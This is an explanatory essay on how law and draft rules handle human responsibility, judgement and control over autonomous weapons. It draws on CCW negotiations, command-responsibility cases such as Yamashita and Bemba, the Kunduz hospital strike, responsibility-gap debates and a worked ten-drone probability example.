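# Human responsibility and human control in rules on autonomous weapons

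## What responsibility, judgement and control each ask of a person

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further action by a human operator. Armed forces have long had simple ones, such as landmines and ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could aim. Newer ones include drones that search an area for a type of vehicle and dive on whatever matches. Governments have discussed rules for these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose 128 member states make decisions by consensus.

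Rules and draft rules on autonomous weapons often require people to keep *responsibility* for the use of force, exercise *judgement* over it, or retain *control* of it. Speakers often use these terms interchangeably, but the requirements differ. Responsibility means that a person or a state answers for a use of force, whatever part a machine played in it. Judgement means that a person assesses whether to use force, though the rule may not specify when. Control means that a person can foresee, limit and, on some readings, stop what the weapon does. A government could assign responsibility by putting a person's name on an order without doing anything to ensure control.

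### What counts as an autonomous weapon system

States agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapon systems on 4 September 2026, when the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body on the subject, adopted its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3). Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, examines the wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Paragraph 25 of the report covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

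A weapon can be autonomous even if a person has told it what kind of thing to look for. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December 2025 draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), states explicitly that a system still counts as autonomous when an operator sets the target's parameters beforehand. It qualifies because nobody intervenes while it finds and strikes a particular object.

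The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, describes how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person switches the weapon on, and it strikes when its sensors detect heat, a shape, a speed or a radar signal that matches a stored "target profile". The user does not choose the specific object and probably will not know which one the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. Such a weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The definition of an autonomous weapon excludes missiles that only steer themselves onto a target a pilot has already picked, and software that only recommends targets to a human.

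The American, Red Cross and Geneva definitions compared in Sari's (2026) working paper share that core, but the limits of the category are less settled. Earlier Geneva drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which excluded equipment that helps a weapon but is not necessary to it. Sari's example is a military weather station that feeds data to a missile battery, which can fire without the data. The chair of the talks said that "operating together" conveys the same meaning. Sari doubts this, because sensors, software and launchers on a network can operate together in loose combinations that change from one strike to the next. The word "capable" widens the category further, to parts that merely could contribute to a strike. These limits matter because nobody can assign control over a weapon without knowing which parts belong to it and who runs them.

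### The rules on attack

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already governs every strike by an autonomous weapon, mainly through three rules.

*Distinction* requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. They may not attack soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. A tank qualifies by its nature, and a hotel qualifies by its use while troops occupy it. The rule also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those with a weapon that the user cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects the user cannot limit.

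*Proportionality* forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The attack's lawfulness depends on what the attacker could reasonably foresee before it, so the death toll alone does not determine whether it was lawful.

*Precautions in attack* are duties on those who plan or decide on an attack. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* stresses that verification concerns the specific object. A commander who knows that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets may still not know whether the object in front of the sensor is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

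All these duties fall on people and states, and autonomous weapons make them harder to perform because the person who must assess a strike does not know which strike the weapon will make. The ICRC holds that an attack begins when a human activates the weapon, since that is the last moment at which a human can assess anything, though it acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an "attack" starts. On its view, the user must be satisfied at activation that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful, throughout the area and period in which it is active, allowing for changes the user can reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under tight limits on targets, time and place. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, does not dispute that someone must assess the strikes. It accepts that distinction restricts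 when, where and how armed forces may use these weapons, but denies that the principle can support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones.

### Four questions to put to each word

Four questions help show what a rule on autonomous weapons requires: whom it binds, when that person must act, what the person must know and be able to do, and what follows a failure. The answers differ for "responsibility", "judgement" and "control" in their ordinary senses, before any treaty or directive adds detail.

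| | Whom it binds | When the person must act | What the person must know and be able to do | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | A state, and any individual whose own conduct broke the law | Mostly afterwards, when someone investigates or brings a claim | Nothing in particular during the attack; afterwards, account for it | Compensation, discipline or prosecution |
| Judgement | Whoever plans, approves or launches the attack | At a point that the rule may leave open, from approval of the mission to the strike | Know enough to assess the attack; be free to refuse it | The decision was defective, even if the weapon happened to hit a tank |
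| Control | The commander or operator, and the state that buys and tests the weapon | Before launch, by setting limits; on stricter readings, until impact | Foresee the weapon's behaviour in those conditions and limit it; on stricter readings, stop it | Nobody should launch the weapon, or someone must halt it |

Responsibility can exist without control. If a bakery's delivery driver carelessly runs over a cyclist while working, the law in many countries makes the bakery pay, even though nobody else at the bakery could have braked. Similarly, a state is responsible for wrongful acts by its armed forces even when a soldier disobeyed orders, and this *state responsibility* does not depend on finding any individual guilty. A commander's criminal liability for subordinates' crimes is narrower and depends partly on what the commander could have prevented.

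A person can also have close control over a weapon without being criminally responsible for the harm it does. A pilot might watch a truck on live video for an hour, wait until the road is clear, and fire a missile that can be steered away until its last few seconds. All the intelligence indicates that the truck carries rockets, but after the strike kills the driver, it turns out to have carried gas bottles for a restaurant. The pilot had about as much control as anyone ever has over a weapon, and probably committed no crime, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent or knowledge and this was an honest mistake. The state may still owe the driver's family an investigation or compensation, but that is the state's responsibility, and more control for the pilot would not have changed it.

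A rule that requires only responsibility requires no change to the weapon. It can give people who expect to answer for a weapon a reason to insist on being able to direct it. But the threat of blame changes behaviour only where a person could have foreseen the harm, and a court that finds the harm unforeseeable will tend to acquit. The incentive is therefore weakest when nobody can predict what the weapon will do, which is also when control is missing.

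Judgement and control are harder to tell apart, mostly because it is unclear when a person must exercise control. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in 2025 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the experts' group, asked delegations whether the law always needs direct control or oversight while the weapon selects and engages targets, or whether people can sometimes exercise control indirectly, before that stage. If earlier control is enough, it looks much like judgement, since a person thinks carefully, sets some limits and then leaves the weapon to operate. But the two still differ. A commander can assess an attack with great care and then release a weapon that goes wherever its sensors lead it, which is judgement without control. An operator with an abort button but no information about what the weapon has found can stop the attack but has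 no basis for deciding whether to.

States may also agree on the word but disagree about what it means. Russia told a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that human control is important for compliance with humanitarian law, but that each state should decide its specific forms and methods, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under that approach, the fourth question has no common answer, because each government would define what counts as failing.

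Negotiators have treated control and responsibility as separate subjects. In the December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS placed judgement and control in one part and responsibility and accountability in another. States "should" ensure judgement and control through measures such as limits on duration and area, but they "must" ensure individual accountability, in line with their existing obligations. On a strict reading, the duty to have someone answer for an attack was firmer than the duty to have someone able to shape it.

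### How far each kind of text binds

The choice of word is only half of the matter, because the same word can appear in documents of very different legal force.

A treaty binds the states that join it, and a state that breaks it is liable under international law. Some treaty rules also bind states that have not joined, because the same rules exist in customary law. The United States never ratified Additional Protocol I of 1977, which contains the fullest written rules on attack, but it accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law. Treaty rules mostly reach individuals indirectly, through domestic law, military orders and criminal courts.

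The September 2026 report is not legally binding. Le Poidevin (2026), reporting for Reuters that March, described the text under discussion as non-binding, and delegates took care to keep it that way. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), France points out that the text is not a treaty, and Portugal adds that the group is not "codifying or developing new international law". The chair said that some delegations would not accept "shall" because it implies treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already have. A non-binding report can repeat a binding rule without weakening it in law, but soldiers and officials who read "should" may take the rule for a suggestion. The report carries some political weight, since any member state could have blocked it and none did. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous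 weapons* (2026) called the agreement a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

A political declaration is a public promise about how governments intend to behave. A government that breaks it risks embarrassment but breaks no law, unless the promise repeats a legal rule.

An internal directive is stricter but applies to far fewer people. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons, which Scharre (2023) sets out with commentary, applies to the military departments, the combatant commands and the other bodies inside the US Department of Defense. An officer who ignores it can face discipline, but the department can rewrite it, and it does not govern any other country's forces. A contract binds only its parties, such as a defence ministry and a software company, and a court can usually enforce it between them. The family of someone the weapon kills is not a party and will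 generally have no claim under it. A contract may therefore contain a firmer promise of human control than any treaty does, but protect fewer people.

### The launch example

A hypothetical case helps test these differences. A commander sends ten drones to attack armoured vehicles in a 2 km by 2 km area. The drones have 30 minutes to attack and no radio link to anyone. Each strikes one object, which has an independent 5% chance of being civilian. One drone hits an ambulance.

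Five per cent sounds small, but it applies ten times. The chance that a given strike is correct is 0.95, so the chance that all ten are correct is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, about 0.60. The chance of at least one wrong strike is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40,

or about 40%. On average such a launch produces half a wrong strike. If the commander wanted the chance of any wrong strike to stay below 5% for the launch as a whole, the error rate per strike would have to fall to about 0.5%.

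Treating the drones' errors as independent is a simplification that probably makes the drones look better than they are. Ten drones with the same software and sensors may well make the same mistake. In the extreme case, where all are right or all are wrong, the chance of any wrong strike drops to 5%, but an error destroys ten civilian objects. The average is still half a wrong strike per launch, so a commander who sees only the average cannot tell the two situations apart.

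The 5% depends on both the drone and the mix of vehicles it comes across. Suppose a drone attacks 95% of the armoured vehicles it comes across and mistakenly attacks 1% of the civilian ones. If it comes across five civilian vehicles for every armoured one, 5% of its strikes will hit civilian vehicles, since 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.05. If civilian traffic triples, perhaps because families are fleeing, the figure rises to nearly 14% even though the drone hasn't changed. The chance of at least one wrong strike among ten is then about 77%. The commander could not get that number from a factory test of the drone alone, because it also depends on the traffic on the roads that day.

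The commander's choice of target is legally about as safe as it could be. The ICRC lists tanks and armoured personnel carriers among the objects that are military by nature. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urges states to confine autonomous weapons to such objects, because their status seldom changes between launch and strike. A civilian bus that carried troops in the morning, by contrast, may be an ordinary bus again by noon. Still, the launch goes beyond what the ICRC describes as normal practice, in which a human supervises almost every autonomous weapon in real time and can intervene.

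The commander did not aim at the ambulance, so the question under the rule of distinction is whether the attack was indiscriminate. The ICRC gives a similar example, in which activating a weapon against troop carriers is an indiscriminate attack if the user could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. On that reading, a commander who knew about the traffic and the 5% error rate would have great difficulty defending the attack, while one who had good grounds to think the area was empty would have a much stronger defence. Ambulances are hard to call unexpected, however, because the first successful strikes will leave people wounded and ambulances will come for them well within the half hour. In the commander's favour, the law of armed conflict sets no permitted error rate, and human crews also hit the wrong vehicle. A 5% error rate would be easier to defend if pilots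 doing the same job had a rate of 10%.

Proportionality fits the case badly because the rule deals mainly with bystanders near a lawful target, and here the drone struck the ambulance itself. The duty to take precautions is a greater problem for the commander. The Lieber Institute reads it as a duty to verify the particular object attacked, but the order specified a category, armoured vehicles, and no person verified what the drone hit. Nor could anyone call off the strike once the ambulance drove in. Whether that breaches the rule depends on whether a radio link, fewer drones, or ten minutes instead of thirty would have been feasible.

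The commander is responsible throughout, having given the order, and the state answers for the commander. The same would be true if the commander had sent a hundred drones over a crowded city. Whether the commander exercised judgement depends on what they considered before launch. If that included the traffic and the ambulances, it satisfies a rule that doesn't specify when judgement must be exercised, even though nobody assesses anything for the next 30 minutes. The commander also limited the area, the time, the number of drones and the type of target, and could have worked out the 40%. The commander arguably had control if control means foreseeing and limiting what the weapon does, but lost it at launch if control includes being able to stop the weapon.

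Finally, suppose the drones now have a radio link, and an operator gets ten seconds of video in which to cancel each strike. The operator can save the ambulance, provided that ten seconds is enough to recognise it and the ten drones do not all find something to strike at once. The state's responsibility for what happens is the same as before.

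## How courts hold commanders responsible for decisions they delegate

Commanders have long delegated decisions to kill to their soldiers, and courts have punished some of them for what those soldiers did. Lawyers call this *command responsibility*, which makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates under the superior's effective control. Several scholars have suggested that it could also cover a commander whose autonomous weapon kills the wrong people.

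### Yamashita and the duty to control troops

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded the Japanese forces in the Philippines from October 1944 until September 1945. During that time his troops murdered civilians and prisoners. Prosecutors listed 123 acts, the first being the killing of more than 25,000 civilians in Batangas province. They charged that Yamashita had "failed to discharge his duty as commander to control the operations" of his troops, but did not allege that he had ordered or taken part in any of the acts. A US military commission sentenced him to death.

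Yamashita's lawyers argued that failing to control his troops was not a crime under the law of war. A majority of the US Supreme Court disagreed (*In re Yamashita*, 1946). It held that commanders have a duty to take suitable steps within their power to protect civilians and prisoners, and can be personally liable for neglecting it. The court did not weigh the evidence against Yamashita. American authorities hanged him on 23 February 1946.

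Justice Frank Murphy, dissenting, thought that Yamashita had little control left to exercise. He argued that American forces had done all they could to wreck Yamashita's communications and chain of command, and were now convicting him of "the crime of inefficiency in controlling your troops". Murphy also objected to the majority's use of the 1907 Hague rules, which partly supported its decision to let the death sentence stand. Those rules require an armed force to have a commander "responsible for his subordinates", but the textbooks Murphy consulted disagreed on what "responsible" meant. In one, it meant answerable to some higher authority, while in another it probably meant only "a capacity of exercising effective control". So it was already unclear in 1946 whether the word referred to answering for troops or controlling them.

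Murphy and the majority disagreed about how much power Yamashita had. Neither would have punished a commander for failing to do the impossible.

### What prosecutors must prove today

Additional Protocol I of 1977 put the doctrine into a treaty. *Duty of commanders*, in The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law, explains that article 87 requires commanders to make sure their troops know the law, prevent breaches and, where necessary, punish those responsible. Under article 86, a subordinate's breach does not absolve superiors if they knew of it, or had information that should have led them to that conclusion, and did not take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or repress it.

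The negotiators of the 1977 Protocol considered the looser phrase "should have known" and dropped it. It came back in the drafting of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), according to a document on the ICC's website. A colonel with an unread report of a massacre on the desk has the information and risks being held responsible under either text. A colonel who never asks for reports has a better defence under the Protocol than under the Statute.

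Under Article 28 of the ICC's *Rome Statute*, a court can convict a military commander for crimes by the commander's forces only if the commander had effective control over them. The article also requires that the commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing crimes or about to, and failed to take "all necessary and reasonable measures" to prevent or repress the crimes or to refer them to the authorities. The knowledge test is stricter for civilian superiors, for whom negligence is not enough.

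Effective control is a matter of fact, and rank alone does not prove it. *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (Spadaro, 2023) lists the signs that ICC judges have looked for, including whether the commander could give orders that troops followed, promote and dismiss people, start investigations, move units in and out of the fighting, and control money, weapons and communications. The judges used these signs to decide whether the commander had the "material ability" to prevent or repress crimes or refer them to the authorities.

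Article 28 also requires the crimes to be "a result of" the commander's failure to exercise control properly. Lawyers disagree about whether this means the prosecution must prove that the failure caused the crime. A comment on the ICC Forum argues that it need not. A causal test is hard to apply to a failure to punish, because that failure comes after the crime.

### Bemba and the remote commander

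Jean-Pierre Bemba led a Congolese armed movement, the MLC, which sent troops into the neighbouring Central African Republic in October 2002. The troops murdered, raped and pillaged until the following March. In 2016 ICC trial judges convicted Bemba under article 28 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. On 8 June 2018 the appeal judges reversed the conviction by three votes to two.

The ICC's *Summary of the Appeal Judgment* (2018) lists seven errors that the majority found in the trial judges' reasoning about "necessary and reasonable measures". According to the majority, the trial judges did not properly appreciate the limits Bemba faced as "a remote commander sending troops to a foreign country", where investigators depended on local cooperation. They also blamed him because the inquiries he ordered achieved little, but the majority held that a commander who orders a measure is not necessarily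 at fault if it is carried out poorly. And they faulted him for not moving troops away from civilians, although the prosecution had never told him that this was part of the case.

The two dissenting judges would have upheld the conviction. They thought the majority had uncritically accepted Bemba's claims about his limited powers, when he could not point to any investigation he had attempted and found impossible. In its initial analysis, Amnesty International tended to agree with critics who said the majority had applied the requirement too narrowly.

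According to the ICC's headnotes to the judgment, the scope of a commander's duty to take measures is "intrinsically connected" to the commander's material ability. This is fair to the accused, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes the threat of punishment will make commanders keep control, because a commander who gives up the ability to intervene also gives up part of the duty to do so. A commander who launches ten drones with no radio link can do nothing about them after launch, so any blame has to attach to what happened before it.

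### A weapon is not a subordinate

Command responsibility concerns a relationship between people. The judges treated promotion and discipline as signs of effective control, but neither applies to a drone. Commanders also have a duty to punish subordinates or report them to a prosecutor, which they cannot do with a drone. As Spadaro argues, a commander who can never do these things lacks effective control in the sense of article 28, however reliably the drone follows instructions. "Control" in a war crimes trial means control over individuals, rather than over a tool as in the debate about autonomous weapons.

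A more basic obstacle is that, under command responsibility, a superior is liable only for a crime that someone else committed. War crimes require a guilty mind, which a weapon does not have. If a drone hits an ambulance, the result is terrible, but the drone has committed no crime for which the commander could be held responsible.

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, argue by contrast that command responsibility can apply to autonomous weapons. They point out that a commander can withdraw a weapon, replace it, or confine it to certain targets, places and times, much as with troops. To answer the objection that a weapon cannot commit a crime, they compare it to a soldier with a legal excuse, such as diminished mental capacity. The soldier escapes punishment, but a superior who let the killing happen may still be guilty. In the same way,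 they argue, a commander who let a weapon carry out a forbidden act may be guilty even though the weapon committed no crime.

Spadaro answers that commanders withdraw, replace and restrict every kind of weapon, including howitzers, which no one considers subordinates. An excuse also applies only to someone who could otherwise be guilty, which a machine cannot be. That seems right on the present wording, since article 28 covers "crimes" by "forces" and the court can try only human beings. The analogy with subordinates may appeal partly because people see autonomous weapons as having agency. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator.

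The doctrine still applies between human superiors and their human subordinates. A brigadier who supervises the commander who launched the ten drones may be liable for failing to stop the launch, but only if the commander committed a crime by launching them. If the commander lacked a guilty mind because of the weapon's autonomy, neither of them is liable.

Spadaro also uses the doctrine to work out how superiors should prevent crimes. They should train operators in how the weapon fails and how to switch it off, limit where and for how long it operates, and collect reports on its attacks. Nobody may have committed a crime in the first wrong strike, but after it everyone has reason to know that another could follow. After the strike on the ambulance, the brigadier might have to ground the drones until engineers have fixed them.

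### What the commander knew

If no subordinate committed a crime, prosecutors have to show that the commander did. The obvious charge is attacking civilians, which under the Rome Statute means "intentionally directing" an attack against them. *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (Bo, 2025) cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that crimes of this kind require direct intent. The commander directed the drones at armoured vehicles, so on that reading that charge would fail. The Statute has no crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The nearest is launching an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm, so that charge depends on what the commander knew.

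Under the general rule in Article 30 of the ICC's statute, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events". If such awareness is enough, the prosecution could argue intent, because the commander knew, or could have worked out, the 5% risk per strike and the 40% risk for the launch as a whole.

How far this gets the prosecution depends on the mental standard.

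| Standard | What the prosecution must prove | The launch of ten drones |
|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | The commander meant to attack civilians | Not met |
| Virtual certainty | The commander knew that a wrong strike would happen | Not met at 5% or 40% |
| Recklessness | The commander knew of a serious risk and took it without good reason | Possibly met, if the commander knew the figures |
| Negligence | A careful commander would have seen the risk | Easier to meet, but not enough for this crime |

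The ICC's appeal judges chose virtual certainty in 2014, in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a militia leader whom the court had convicted of using child soldiers. According to the ICC's headnote to that judgment, "will occur" refers to events that are virtually certain. A 40% chance is far below that standard, and even the 77% chance when fleeing families triple the civilian traffic would probably fall short.

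Earlier pre-trial decisions had accepted a form of *dolus eventualis*, according to Mohamed Badar, a scholar of criminal law. This is the civil-law idea that people can intend a result they merely foresee and reconcile themselves to. If the risk is substantial, a court can infer intent because the accused knew of it and went ahead. If the risk is low, the accused must have clearly accepted that the harm might happen. Under that test, much depends on whether judges measure the risk per drone, where 5% looks low, or per launch, where 40% looks substantial. Other pre-trial judges rejected *dolus eventualis* in the Bemba case in 2009. The German scholar Kai Ambos replied that some stricter versions of it might still fit article 30, but the Lubanga appeal has made that argument much harder to win.

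Counting by the launch has strange consequences. If each drone has a 5% chance of making a wrong strike and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike passes 99% at about 90 drones (1 − 0.95^90 ≈ 0.99). A commander who sends 90 drones, or orders nine launches of ten, is therefore virtually certain that some civilian object will be hit. It would be odd if the ninth launch were a crime and the first, with the same risk, were not. It would also be odd if a fault common to all 90 drones helped the defence because it lowered the chance of any wrong strike to 5%, even though the expected number of wrong strikes stayed at 4.5.

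Generals who order thousands of ordinary air strikes know that some will go wrong, and courts do not usually treat that knowledge as intent to kill civilians. With an autonomous weapon, a court would probably ask whether the commander was certain that a particular launch would go wrong or that a particular object would be wrongly hit. This test avoids making every air campaign a crime, but it also lets a commander keep launching a weapon that averages one wrong strike for every two launches.

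Additional Protocol I may be easier for prosecutors to use. Under the Protocol, attacking civilians "wilfully" is a grave breach, which states must treat as a war crime. Spadaro notes that the Red Cross commentary on the Protocol interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took the same approach in 2003 when it convicted General Stanislav Galić over the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. In *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes*, Cox (2021) disputes that such rulings show that recklessness is enough for war crimes in general under customary law. This dispute matters a great deal for countries that are not party to the Protocol, such as the United States.

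If recklessness suffices, a commander who worked out the 40% and launched anyway could well be convicted. The court would then examine the commander's reasons, such as whether the armoured vehicles were about to overrun a town and whether four drones could have done the job. A commander who never worked out the 40% is safer, because recklessness requires awareness of the risk. This gives commanders a reason not to ask the engineers for the error rate. Oddly, article 28 lets a court convict commanders for what they "should have known" about their soldiers, but not for what they should have known about their drones.

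Lowering the standard would not cover every case either. The Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute* summarises an article in which Bo finds that people working with autonomous systems would often not meet even the lower standard of *dolus eventualis*, because the machine changes how they see and understand the risk.

If the drones have a radio link, an operator might see the ambulance on video and fail to cancel an attack they didn't launch. Prosecutors may have no clear charge against that operator, because the Rome Statute has no general rule that makes a failure to act a crime, apart from article 28, which requires a human subordinate. In Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Bo considers a similar case, where a weapon programmed to hit tanks attacks a bus full of civilians and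 its operator could have suspended the attack. Bo regards the criminalisation of such failures as one of the gaps in the law of war crimes.

### The Kunduz hospital strike

On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship destroyed a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. The attack killed 14 staff members, 24 patients and four caretakers, according to Stars and Stripes' *16 military personnel punished for deadly hospital airstrike in Afghanistan* (2016). A human crew selected the building and fired on it, with a human controller and a ground commander on the radio, and no autonomous weapon was involved.

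The crew had a physical description of the building they were looking for, which the Taliban held and which was about 400 metres from the hospital. The hospital roughly matched that description. MSF had given US officials the hospital's correct coordinates, and staff had entered them in the military's no-strike database, but the crew did not have ready access to it during the strike. The *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, from CENTCOM, the US command for the region, reports that the aircraft opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. and that MSF began alerting US officials at about 2:19. The warning passed through several levels of command before the ground commander halted the strike at about 2:38, some 19 minutes after MSF first raised the alarm.

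The investigation blamed human errors, compounded by process and equipment failures, and found that nobody involved knew the building was a hospital. The US commander in Afghanistan concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. But CENTCOM (2016) said in its press release of 29 April that this was not a war crime, a label "typically reserved for intentional acts".

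Sixteen service members, including a general, faced possible discipline. Senior officers suspended some personnel or removed them from command, and issued reprimands, counselling and retraining. CENTCOM warned that a reprimand could limit a career, while DW's *US military* (2016) said the reprimands would effectively end careers. DW also reported that nobody faced criminal charges. The senior officers had decided administrative measures were enough because the errors were unintentional and equipment failures had contributed.

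John Sifton of Human Rights Watch called the supposed need for intent "flatly wrong", Courthouse News reported. Meinie Nicolai of Doctors Without Borders (MSF) said in a statement published by the organisation that the strike did not have to be intentional to be a grave breach. They have a point if recklessness is enough. But even then, a prosecutor would have had to show that someone realised the building might be protected and attacked it anyway, and the investigation did not report finding such a person.

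But apart from the law of war crimes, US military law also punishes neglect of duty and negligent homicide, and neither requires intent to hit a hospital. So the lack of charges was partly a choice by senior officers about how to treat a mistake. Putting a human at the controls of the ten drones would not by itself have led to a trial over the ambulance.

### The responsibility gap and the commander's answer

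The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the *responsibility gap* in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Matthias argued that the manufacturer or operator of a machine is traditionally held responsible for what it does because they can know and control its behaviour. But if a machine keeps changing its own rules as it operates, nobody can fully predict what it will do, so it is unfair to blame anybody. In Matthias's view, society must therefore either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

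Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender, and considered who would be to blame. The programmers may have warned that the aircraft could make such choices. The commander didn't choose this target, and the more autonomous the aircraft is, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choices. Punishing the aircraft makes no sense if it cannot suffer. Sparrow thought a just war requires someone to answer for each death, so he concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

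Lawyers define the gap more narrowly. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, says it exists when no human has the guilty mind that the crime requires. The ten drones meet Jain's definition but hardly meet Matthias's, because their behaviour is predictable on average and the commander could have estimated the risk before launch. Matthias's definition fits newer systems better. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that software agents that set goals and plan for themselves can behave in ways that nobody programmed or can readily explain.

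The usual military reply is that the commander is responsible for the decision to launch, and this has some force against Sparrow's argument. A driver who sets off blindfolded is to blame even though they cannot predict which pedestrian the car will hit, or whether it will hit one. Similarly, a commander who releases a weapon that nobody understands is at fault for releasing it. But convicting the commander on this basis would require recklessness to be sufficient, which the ICC's reading of article 30 does not generally allow. The commander must also have been able to recognise the danger, and Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) observes that commanders often lack the technical expertise to do so.

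Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, accepts that there is a responsibility gap but thinks critics exaggerate it. A soldier who attacks a vehicle honestly believing it is an enemy tank commits no war crime, so the gap already exists without autonomous weapons. Heller thinks these weapons are a problem only if they widen it, and he expects them to misidentify fewer targets than people do.

Bo replies that nobody can currently compare human and machine error rates. Armed forces do not publish good figures for human targeting errors, and a system's accuracy on one set of test data may not hold in the next battle. People and machines also make errors together. A programmer chooses the examples from which a system learns, the system recommends a target, and an officer approves it in seconds. Bo is persuasive about the missing figures, which leave Heller's prediction unproven but not refuted.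 If the drone with a 5% error rate did replace pilots with a measured rate of 10%, there would be fewer wrong strikes and fewer that went unpunished.

Bo also worries that courts will close the gap by blaming the wrong person. As automated systems took over more of the flying, investigators still blamed the pilot for some aviation accidents. An operator with ten seconds of video could easily be blamed for a bad launch order. When Bo wrote in 2025, no prosecutor had brought a war crimes case over an autonomous weapon or an AI targeting system. Bo expects future trials to depend less on intent and more on whether the accused could foresee and understand the risk.

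### Making the state answer

A state may be responsible even if no individual is guilty, and nobody has to prove what the commander was thinking. The state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaks one of its international obligations, and its soldiers' acts in the conflict count as its own. Under Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict that violates the Protocol's rules must also pay compensation if the case demands it.

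A claimant must still prove a breach. In the ambulance case, the most promising argument is that the state breached its duty to take precautions. As Spadaro points out, international law does not make a breach of that duty a crime in itself, but the state can be responsible for it. The claimant would argue that a radio link or a shorter flight time was feasible. If that argument succeeds, the state is liable even if the commander was merely careless, so its liability extends much further than criminal liability. If the state had taken every feasible precaution and the ambulance appeared unexpectedly, the state has broken no rule and owes nothing, so state responsibility only partly fills the gap.

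Victims also need somewhere to bring their claims. Foreign states are generally immune from lawsuits over what their armed forces do in war, and the International Court of Justice upheld that immunity in 2012 even for grave crimes by German forces in the Second World War. Families usually depend on their own government to pursue the claim, or on what the attacker chooses to pay. After Kunduz, CENTCOM reported condolence payments to more than 170 individuals and families, and the Pentagon approved $5.7 million to rebuild the facility. Oxford Political Review's *Who Is to Blame for the Doings of the Death Machine?* (2026) treats this as a question of the victims' right to a remedy and uses landmines as a precedent. Under the 1997 treaty that bans anti-personnel mines, states that can afford it are expected to help mine victims, even if nobody has found out who laid the mine.

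Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, has proposed new civil liability for states. Crootof's *War Torts* (2016) starts from the fact that nobody is directly liable under criminal law for a violation that nobody intended or recklessly caused. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer must compensate the victim, and Crootof argues that states should owe such compensation for serious violations by autonomous weapons, without proof of fault. In a 2022 article, Crootof extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks that harm civilians, so the ambulance crew's families would have a claim even if the commander had done everything right. No treaty has created such a system, and states that are reluctant to pay for their mistakes are unlikely to agree quickly to pay for lawful attacks too.

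Compensation may also be the wrong kind of response. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026), the political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that scholars have still not bridged the gap in a way that takes moral responsibility seriously. She sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force answer to those it affects as human beings. A payment from a defence ministry does not obviously provide that kind of answer, although a family that has lost its income may care more about the payment.

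Liability without fault could still affect how much control people keep, depending on how much compensation is owed. Suppose a state owed $1 million for every wrong strike. Launching ten drones produces half a wrong strike on average, so each launch would cost $500,000 in expected compensation. A radio link that let an operator catch half of the errors would save $250,000 per launch, giving the state a good financial reason to fit one. At $5,000 per wrong strike, the link would save $1,250 per launch.

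## The United States directive and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

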